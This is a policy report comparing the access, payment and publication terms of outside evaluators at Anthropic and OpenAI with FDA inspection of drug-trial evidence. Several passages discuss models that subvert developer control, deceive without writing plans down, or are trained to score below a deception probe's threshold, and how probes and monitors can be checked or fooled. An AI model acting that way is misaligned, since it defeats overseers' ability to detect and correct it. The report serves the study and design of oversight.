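In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, whether or not its rivals did the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, as Charnock and colleagues report.

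Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker than Altman's, because a company could keep it by hiring a firm to send prompts to a finished model. Mowshowitz notes that when OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it said it was meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

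Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI named four areas to test and seven principles to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay because a published flaw is most dangerous before it is fixed. The delay makes less sense for a finding that the company's tests are poor, because that gives an attacker little to use.

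### The agreements compared

The first table shows what each evaluator may study. It draws on announcements by Anthropic and Transluce, on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and on OpenAI's terms as Mowshowitz quotes them. "Unclear" marks points that these public descriptions do not settle.

| Evaluator and host | People and time | What it may examine | Activations or weights |
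|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October | Tools and systems similar to those of Anthropic's own risk team | Unclear |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Staff unclear, funding planned for five years | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Unclear |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring systems | Not on OpenAI's list |
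| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | The internals of models, especially during training | Activations, but copies of weights unclear |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not on OpenAI's list |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, staff unclear | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and OpenAI's alignment tests | Not in the published terms |

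Some details of METR's position at Anthropic come from press reports. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic gave six METR evaluators company hardware and desks. Boero (2026) confirms the number in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* and reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

The second table covers money and publication, and leaves out SecureBio, about whose terms little is public.

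| Evaluator and host | Payment | Control over what the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | None | METR reaches its own conclusions. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November assessment. |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Unclear |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear | Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
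| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. |
| METR at OpenAI | None, under METR's usual policy | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Transluce has editorial control, apart from redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models. |

Transluce's agreement also lets it take disputes about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of its foundation's board. Transluce may also go to the committee directly. OpenAI's listed protocols for embedded assessments in general include dispute resolution and rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

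There seems to be no public agreement of this kind at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The closest precedent for Google DeepMind and Meta is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents act against the companies that use them. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a collection of METR's posts about the study, says that the companies let METR test internal models and see their chains of thought. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. Google and Meta have therefore accepted outside testing of internal models, at least for a month, without placing evaluators inside the company.

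### Could any of these evaluators run a probe?

Goodfire can almost certainly run internal-state monitors. It will embed interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, with the developer and analyse models with its own platform. The terms Mowshowitz quotes cover monitoring training runs, finding faults and improving alignment. A model's weights change throughout training, so a probe fitted early in a run may need refitting later. Goodfire's staff are well placed to refit it because they work beside the people running the training.

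The arrangement is a poor model for an independent audit, though, because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve its models. If those improvements include training against Goodfire's probes, an auditor would need different probes. OpenAI could reasonably employ Goodfire to improve its models and still need someone else to check them.

It is more surprising that OpenAI's list of what Apollo will get for the first stage of their agreement does not include activations. In May 2026 Apollo asked for activations by default wherever a model might recognise a test. The agreement covers four claims about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control: that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.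 A probe would be especially useful for the last claim, because a model might plan without writing its plan down.

The list includes training checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Apollo can run a probe on a checkpoint if its staff may load it and run their own code on it, since they can then read any activation. If they may only send it prompts, they can compare the model's behavior at different stages but can't read its activations. OpenAI also promises "the tools and compute" for independent testing, which could mean either kind of access.

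METR's agreement with OpenAI is a little more specific. METR's access to the largest reinforcement learning run includes sampling from checkpoints, which normally means having the model generate text. METR may decide what to look for in that run, and OpenAI wants it to find failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. This works well for finding misbehaviour that appears in the text, and if METR later got activations, it could use what it finds as labelled examples for a probe.

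Transluce could ask OpenAI to let it read activations from one released model. It may use some of its own tools on the available models, and it will publish which requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined. The request would therefore lead to either a useful experiment or a public refusal. Six weeks is probably enough to fit and test a simple probe, provided that approval doesn't take most of that time.

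Six METR employees with the same tools as Anthropic's risk team might have more access to activations than any of these groups except Goodfire. Anthropic's staff used probes and verbalisers on Claude Mythos Preview. But the staff who assess risks may not be the ones who run such tools, so "employee-like" access does not necessarily include them. It would help if Anthropic said which employees it meant.

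### What inside access has changed

The most informative results so far come from METR's work at Anthropic, and they concern the company's claims about risk rather than the inside of a model. Anthropic argues in its published risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of these reports with increasing access.

In May 2026, before it had a team inside Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI that automates research in the company's February report, using the report and some non-public material. This access was enough for METR to find that the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared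 since the report, including its own tests.

In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, METR's best guess was again that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of the company's safeguards. METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

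For the November assessment, METR looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

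METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own index of model ability gave a factor of 1.9, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

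The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the report, described in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

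The public statement was consistent with these figures but gave readers little idea of how close the figures were to two. This mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

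None of this required a probe, because the disputed facts were in a private report and in company data. Access to activations alone would not have revealed them. An evaluator who has to choose between activations and internal documents should probably choose documents to check whether a company's claims are accurate, and activations to check whether a model is hiding something.

### Disputes over redaction

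Readers have to take on trust much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could speed up other AI developers.

This is a better reason than embarrassment, because if faster AI development is dangerous, so is publishing the methods that speed it up. But the reason also suits a company that wants to stay ahead of its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led to a particular cut. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Other experts, who did not see that evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

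METR secured the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Readers can use the table to see how much of the argument is missing, but they cannot use it to check the argument.

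OpenAI made fewer important cuts to the Hugging Face report. METR states that, apart from cuts disclosed in the text, the company removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after feedback from the company.

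The researchers wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. Their candour makes the report more credible, but it also shows that an unpaid evaluator may soften a report to be invited back.

Apollo's agreement also bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (a company attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having a casual remark reported as fact, but it could also delay or prevent publication of an accurate warning from an employee who has no documents to support it.

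If an evaluator's probe found signs of unwritten deception in 4% of an unreleased model's runs, the oversight committee would receive the result under Transluce's terms, but the public would not. If the model were already on sale, Transluce could publish the 4% figure, but OpenAI could ask it to remove details that OpenAI considered intellectual property, which might include the layer probed, the examples used to fit the probe and the false alarm rate. Readers would then see a worrying figure without being able to judge its reliability. An agreement for internal-state monitoring should therefore allow the evaluator to publish the monitor's error rates, which reveal very little about how the company built the model.

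### How close is this to an employee's access?

The sharpest complaint about OpenAI's programme is that it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the four groups as credible partners but concludes that the programme does not meet the promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

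In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

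OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to other employees and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both descriptions may be accurate. Source code, checkpoints and training data are much more than evaluators usually get. OpenAI also has reason to restrict Slack, where a single search could turn up research secrets unrelated to the assessment. The limits on conversation are harder to defend, because employees often know which tests failed or which results their colleagues distrust. Someone building a probe would want to ask about these things, and the most useful person to ask may not be on a list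 that management drew up.

A related problem is that the developer controls the scope. OpenAI chose the dates of the Hugging Face inquiry and the training run that METR will study, and it must approve Transluce's staff. These choices are defensible, since an inquiry needs limits, the largest run is a sensible place to start, and a company has to screen people who will work on its systems. But a developer that was hiding something would want the same powers. Transluce's promise to publish refused requests partly addresses this, because it would let outsiders see a suspicious limit.

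The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Developers use their newest models internally first, and one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI called "highly persistent". METR discussed that model in a public report with some redactions, so OpenAI has already shown that it can let outsiders publish findings about an unreleased model and still protect its secrets. Transluce's complete findings will at least reach the Safety and Security Committee, whose members can act on them even if nobody else hears of them.

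### Who pays?

METR and Transluce take no money from the companies they assess here, but they accept help in kind. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free model use in the Hugging Face inquiry. An evaluator that had to pay for this would be more independent but could afford far fewer inquiries. The free use is a minor concern as long as the company cannot cut it off when it dislikes the results.

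Some of the other evaluators have larger commercial interests. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is independent, but a company that sells interpretability tools gains from a good relationship with OpenAI whether or not it is for sale. Apollo also has a product, called Watcher, alongside its research.

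The Accenture agreement involves the most money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

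Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it may not need Anthropic's business to survive. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a report that frightened customers could hurt its sales. A billion dollars would pay for far more staff than METR can offer. The public would have more reason to trust the work of those staff if Accenture accepted the same publication rules as METR.

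### GovAI's seven questions

Charnock and colleagues organise their GovAI paper around seven choices that a developer and an evaluator have to make. METR's work at Anthropic from August to October and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are good cases for examining these choices because their terms are fairly well documented.

GovAI wants assessments to cover at least how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned. The March pilot dealt with monitoring, but METR's autumn assessment was about the speed of research and fell largely outside these areas. Transluce will cover part of the alignment question by studying OpenAI's alignment tests. It may discover that the tests are poor without learning whether the models are safe.

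Evaluators can gather information from technical systems, staff and documents. GovAI recommends giving them the same access as employees who do similar assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, and says that a developer should explain any refusal. This standard would include activations wherever a company's own researchers use them. METR conducted interviews and had access to internal data and the private risk report. Transluce will have access to models, transcripts and documents about OpenAI's safety arguments. It has to ask for anything more, and the published terms do not require OpenAI to explain a refusal.

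GovAI prefers that evaluators have a continuous presence rather than a fixed visit, because models and safeguards change quickly. The case is even stronger for probes, which need to be rechecked after each substantial update. METR's assessment lasted eleven weeks. Two weeks before it ended, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Transluce's pilot has a fixed length, and a broader assessment is planned for early 2027, when a probe that Transluce fitted in December might be out of date.

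Evaluators can visit when the developer invites them, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced. GovAI recommends continuous work with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Transluce will start at a time agreed with OpenAI, which gives the company a chance to prepare. It is harder to prepare for a team that is always on site. Advance preparation hardly matters for a review of old transcripts, but it could matter a great deal for checking whether a monitor is switched on.

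The terms for evaluators working inside AI companies include access rights, security, independence and legal protection. Neither METR nor Transluce takes payment, and both work with the developer's equipment. GovAI suggests supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, and having them wait before they join a competitor. Transluce will describe its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. If every embedded evaluator did so, readers could compare the agreements without piecing them together from announcements and newspaper reports.

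A company may say nothing about an evaluator's review, confirm that it took place, or allow a summary or a detailed report. GovAI recommends detailed reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right for the developer to remove sensitive information. METR published a detailed report, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so the redactions seem broader than GovAI recommends. Transluce plans to publish a full account of its methods and findings, except for anything about internal-only models, so it has less editorial control than the AI Evaluator Forum demanded in its open letter.

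GovAI recommends that a named senior employee be accountable for responding to findings, and that unresolved problems go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also suggests eventually having a government body for the worst cases. Transluce already has direct access to OpenAI's committee. METR's clearest way to press Anthropic has been to publish its conclusions, which works only while the company cares what the public thinks.

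GovAI also wants the developer to publish a plan listing which recommendations it will adopt, and then to report on its progress. That would partly address Apollo's worry that embedded evaluations achieve little if nobody acts on them. For an internal-state monitor, the plan could specify what alarm rate would make the company stop using a model internally, and who would decide. The company and the evaluator should ideally agree on this before the evaluator runs the probe, when neither knows the result.

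## How do drug regulators check a company's secret evidence?

Anthropic and OpenAI invited the evaluators who work inside them, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not need an invitation. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the FDA its evidence, including records on individual patients, and let inspectors check where that evidence came from. The agency keeps much of this material confidential, but outside researchers have sometimes obtained the same kinds of records later, so there is good evidence on what deep access reveals and how much of it reaches the public.

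### Who does what in a drug trial

The company, called the sponsor, designs and pays for the trial. It first writes a protocol, which sets out what the trial will measure and how the sponsor will analyse the results. Hospitals and clinics then treat the patients and fill in a case report form for each one.

*EFSPI/PSI working group on data sharing*, a guide for academic researchers, explains that a company applying for approval must submit electronic patient-level data so that an FDA statistician can repeat its analysis. *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents* (Turner, 2005) says that FDA reviewers also typically go back to the protocol to check that the company did not choose its hypothesis after seeing the results. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* (Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how going back to the protocol can change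 the conclusion. A prominent article reported that the painkiller celecoxib caused less major bleeding than similar drugs over six months. Regulators looked at the results after one year, as the protocol specified, and could not confirm the benefit.

Repeating an analysis does not help if someone invented the data, so inspectors also visit a sample of trial sites. They spend several days checking that patients gave consent and that doctors followed the protocol, and may compare hospital notes with the data the site sent to the sponsor. In fiscal year 2013, one FDA programme carried out 644 such inspections and gave about 2% of them its most serious rating. The agency typically ignores data from sites with that rating when it judges a drug.

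While a trial is running, the sponsor's own staff often do not know which patients are receiving the drug. Many sponsors therefore appoint a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who see the unblinded results and advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* notes that the committee is often the only group that sees these results. This secrecy protects the trial, because a sponsor who knew the interim results might change the trial to fit those results.

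The data monitoring committee has less power than its access suggests. The sponsor sets it up and makes the final decision, as Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024) explains. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency research, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). FDA's newer guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), was still a draft in July 2026.

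Committees also have to allow for how many times they look at the data. If a committee tested an ineffective drug five times as the data came in, each time at the usual 5% significance level, it would wrongly find an effect about 14% of the time. Committees therefore usually demand much stronger evidence at the early looks.

### Inspection powers and trade secrets

The FDA's main inspection power is section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets its officers enter drug factories and similar premises at reasonable times. For prescription drugs, they may also examine records, but not financial data, prices or most personnel files. Separate rules on experimental drugs require sponsors and trial doctors to let the FDA inspect their trial records, and refusing an inspection is an offence.

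The same Act forbids anyone to exploit trade secrets learned through these powers or to reveal them outside the government and the courts. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be fired. An exemption in the Freedom of Information Act lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential business information from people who request its documents.

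The embedded evaluators depend on contracts for all of this, and each company negotiates its own. A statute imposes the same duties on every company, and a company cannot end the inspections because it disliked the last report. The list of exclusions is also a useful model. Congress gave inspectors wide access to the evidence about a drug but not to the company's entire business, and a law on AI could similarly cover a model's test records but not, for example, its developer's pricing plans.

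### Study 329

In 2001, Martin Keller and colleagues published the results of Study 329, in which the company SmithKline Beecham (now GSK) tested the antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents with depression. They reported that the drug was effective and safe. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial from the company's records and concluded that the drug was neither.

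In the trial, 275 patients received paroxetine, an older antidepressant or a placebo. On a standard depression scale, scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. The difference was not statistically significant and was well below the protocol's 4-point threshold for a meaningful difference. The only significant benefits in the 2001 article were on four measures that were not in the protocol.

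The figures for harm changed much more. These are the counts for the 93 patients on paroxetine:

| Source | Harmful events of any kind | Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 265 | 5 |
| Company's full study report | 338 | 7 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 481 | 11 |

The reanalysis found two patients in the placebo group with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, one of them a doubtful case. The 2001 article had left out types of event that affected fewer than 5% of patients. The company's coding system filed suicidal behaviour under "emotional lability", where few readers would look for it. Le Noury and colleagues also counted events that occurred as patients came off the drug.

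The researchers could make most of these corrections without the most sensitive records. The company's full report, whose appendices listed each patient's problems, was enough to recalculate the drug's benefit and count the 11 patients. But the listings were incomplete. In the original case report forms for 31 patients on paroxetine, the researchers found 159 harmful events, while the listings included only 136. More than half of the 23 missing events were psychiatric. An evaluator who receives a developer's summary of its monitor's alarms has a similar problem, because alarms may be missing from the summary or appear under a harmless heading.

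The forms came to about 77,000 pages, and GSK made them available only through a remote desktop, which the researchers called "the periscope". They could see one page at a time and could not print, sort or annotate the pages. Checking 93 forms took about 1,000 hours. At that rate, all 275 would have taken almost 3,000 hours, so the team left two-thirds of them unread. The forms they did check were also missing at least 1,000 pages.

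GSK had technically given the reanalysis team access to all 275 forms, though with pages missing. An agreement to let evaluators read activations through a remote interface could fall short in the same way unless it also let them sort the data and run their own code on it. GSK also had to approve the reanalysis plan, and the approval took about five weeks. A similar delay would use up most of a six-week visit to an AI company.

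The reanalysis also has weaknesses. The researchers chose this trial because they already suspected it, and two of them had done paid or expert work for people suing drug companies, including GSK. They admit that other reasonable coding choices would give somewhat different figures. However, they coded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and they published their data so that others could check it. GSK maintained that the 2001 article honestly reflected its authors' views.

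The FDA never approved paroxetine for depression in adolescents. But American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, and for years the published article was the main account of the trial available to them.

### Tamiflu

Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, reviewed the flu drugs Tamiflu and Relenza, which governments had stockpiled for a pandemic. They obtained 107 full study reports from the two manufacturers and the European Medicines Agency instead of relying on journal articles. They analysed 20 trials of Tamiflu with 9,623 participants and 26 of Relenza with 14,628.

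In adults, Tamiflu shortened the time to first relief of symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It caused nausea in about one extra patient in 28 and vomiting in one extra patient in 22. It had no significant effect on how many adults went to hospital, although the trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The reports did not settle whether Tamiflu prevents pneumonia. The drug seemed to reduce pneumonia by one percentage point when patients reported it themselves, but the effect was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed form. None of the trials had defined pneumonia in advance, and more access cannot recover measurements that nobody took. Similarly, activations recorded during a developer's tests will not show how a model behaves in situations the tests did not include.

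The argument about the drugs also continued after the review. Two years later, *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* (Penttinen and Catchpole, 2016) stated that European countries still generally recommended them for hospital patients with severe flu.

These two cases are famous partly because the results were embarrassing, and they make secret evidence look worse than it usually is. Burgwinkel and colleagues cite a finding that 35% of published reanalyses reached a different conclusion from the original, but researchers may prefer to reanalyse trials they distrust. When they had five teams of doctoral students reanalyse a German cancer trial, most of the teams reproduced its main result. Some errors are also innocent. Burgwinkel and colleagues describe a 2018 trial of a programme that seemed to help lung patients, until the researchers found that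 a coding error had swapped the two groups and the programme had actually done harm. A developer testing a probe might make a similar mistake by accidentally swapping the labels "honest" and "deceptive", and anyone with the underlying data could catch it.

### Findings that stayed in the files

The FDA's inspectors occasionally find serious problems, and doctors seldom hear about them. Charles Seife, who teaches journalism at New York University, collected documents on inspections between 1998 and 2013 that received the most serious rating. The documents mentioned about 600 trials, but the agency had blacked out so much that he could not identify most of them. He wrote in Slate (2015) that he and his students identified some of them by comparing the documents with trial databases.

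*Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) matched specific violations to 57 published trials. In 22 of them, the agency had cited researchers for false information. Only three of the 78 resulting journal articles mentioned the problems, although for 59 of the articles the inspection had ended at least six months before publication. Seife found no later corrections or retractions. The sample depends on which documents the agency failed to redact fully, so the true share of articles that omit such problems could be higher or lower.

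In one trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, the FDA gave its worst rating to eight of the 16 sites it inspected and judged the whole study unreliable. The published articles do not mention this. In a trial of a similar drug, apixaban, a Chinese site had apparently altered patients' records. Without that site's data, the drug's apparent reduction in deaths was no longer statistically significant.

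Whole trials can also go unpublished. *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting* (2008) describes how Lisa Bero and colleagues compared FDA reviews of 33 new drugs with the journal articles about them. A quarter of the trials were unpublished, mostly those with unfavourable results. The published articles left out a quarter of the main outcomes from the other trials.

In these cases, the agency's access served its main purpose by letting reviewers discount bad data when they decided on a drug. But doctors, who also make decisions about drugs, did not have the same information. OpenAI's ban on publishing Transluce's findings about internal-only models could create the same information gap. A law that gives a public authority access to models should therefore specify which findings the authority must publish.

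### Publication in Europe and the United States

European regulators have traditionally received less data than the FDA but published more of what companies send them. In *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level*, Thomas Lang reports that in about 2014 the European Medicines Agency's committee decided on new drugs without electronic patient-level data, relying on assessments of the companies' reports. The agency began a pilot in 2022 to analyse patient-level data itself.

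Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, the European agency publishes the clinical reports that companies submit, after removing personal details and a narrow class of commercial secrets. It suspended most of this work in 2018, during its move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in 2023. The FDA publishes redacted versions of its own reviewers' reports on approved drugs, but does not routinely publish the companies' full study reports. The Tamiflu review depended partly on reports that the European agency had released.

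The policy leaves out patient-level data, which outsiders must request from the companies. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (2022) found that companies rarely shared such data for the main studies behind European approvals, even when they had a data-sharing policy. Researchers could reanalyse only a few trials, and they mostly confirmed the original results.

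The best arrangement for AI would probably borrow from both agencies. A few people would get the sensitive data under strict confidentiality, as at the FDA, and the public would routinely get a detailed report, as in Europe. For a deception probe, that report should include at least the error rates.

### A drug trial and a model audit compared

Most parts of drug regulation have a rough equivalent in the monitoring of AI models:

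| Drug regulation | Equivalent for a model | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-level data | Transcripts and activations, with the labels used to test a probe | Repeat the developer's analysis and try another threshold |
| Protocol | A written plan that fixes the probe, the threshold and the test cases | Notice if the developer changed the test after seeing the results |
| Site inspection | Checks on the developer's premises | Confirm that the probe ran on the right model and that nobody removed alarms from the records |
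| Data monitoring committee | An outside group that sees a monitor's live results in confidence | Warn of danger without giving the developer scores to train against |

The monitoring committee is perhaps the most useful precedent, because it lets outsiders see results that the company's own staff do not. An auditor who wants to keep a probe's scores from the people training the model is asking for a restriction that drug companies already accept. A committee for AI would need more independence, though, if the developer could choose its members and ignore its advice.

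The comparison fails in several places. A drug stays the same after approval, or at least the company must tell the FDA about important changes to how it makes the drug. Developers update their models often, and each substantial update may require a new check of the probe. Drug regulators also oversee companies much less effectively after approval than before it. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

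Patient data is also a different kind of secret from model weights. It may help a rival win approval for its own version of a drug, but nobody can make the drug from it, and the formula is usually public in a patent. A copy of a model's weights is the product itself. The FDA's long record of holding patient data therefore gives little reassurance about a regulator holding weights, though it is a better precedent for handing over activations from chosen test prompts.

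AI is in some respects easier to check than a drug. The FDA mostly reanalyses trials that companies have already run, because repeating a trial would take years and expose more patients to risk. An evaluator who can run a model can repeat a test in minutes and add a hundred new ones. So drug regulation is a precedent for inspecting a company's evidence, but not really for regulators running their own experiments, which weight-level access would allow.

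An AI inspector would also lack the independent records that drug inspectors rely on. Hospitals keep their own notes on patients, so a drug inspector can compare the company's records with notes that different people made for a different purpose. An AI developer controls the machines that produce both the transcript and the activations. A site visit to an AI company would have to make up for this with supervised reruns or a signed hardware record of which model ran.

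### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

The idea of an FDA for AI became popular in 2023, when Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus and critic of the AI industry, proposed to Congress that a regulator weigh risks and benefits before large-scale release. Carpenter and Ezell list several other proposals, including one from Microsoft, for licences to develop models, release them or run large data centres. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider requiring approval for frontier models, but only after they have the means to do so.

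Under these proposals, as in drug regulation, a company has to run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the power to require tests and the power to decide on approval reinforce each other. A company tests more carefully if it needs the regulator's approval, and it behaves well because it will need approval again for its next product.

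Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI is ready for drug-style approval. Regulators can test for liver damage and estimate how often a drug causes it, but nobody has comparable measures for most of the harms that people fear from AI. It is also hard to say when a modified model counts as a new product. An unreleased model could do harm if stolen, while a failed drug on a shelf is fairly harmless, so a regulator might have to approve some training runs as well as releases. Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests and experience with milder regulation could solve some of these problems.

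Unreliable measurement is a serious obstacle to any rule based on probes. A regulator that approved models whose deception scores stayed below a set limit would be relying on probes that often fail on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Developers would also have a strong reason to train their models to score below that limit.

The political debate became more heated in May 2026, when the New York Times reported that President Trump was considering a government veto over new models. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argued that mandatory vetting would do little for security and greatly harm innovation and competition. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) compared the idea to the FDA's delays in approving promising medicines. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a general-purpose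 model could hold back progress in many industries at once, and that large companies can more easily pay for lawyers and withstand long waits than start-ups and universities can.

In June, the White House issued an executive order on frontier AI that set up a voluntary evaluation process. The order's text rules out treating it as a licensing regime, but the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, doubts that the process is really voluntary. It also warns that an AI version of the FDA could punish companies the government dislikes, which is especially worrying for a product that helps people write and speak.

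Most of these arguments are about the veto and are much weaker against inspection. A public authority could have the right to examine a developer's test data, visit its offices and publish what it finds, without any power to delay a release. That would avoid most of the harm caused by delay, and a rule limited to the few developers of frontier models would not burden start-ups. Political misuse would still be a danger, since a hostile government could also harass a company with inspections. And if an authority with no veto found something dangerous, it would have to rely on publicity, other laws or the developer's good will.

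The FDA is considering how to learn about AI models that companies want to keep secret. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. Device makers often build on another company's model without knowing its details. The paper suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency for use in assessing the device. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to existing practice for drugs, in which the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what is in it without telling the drug company.

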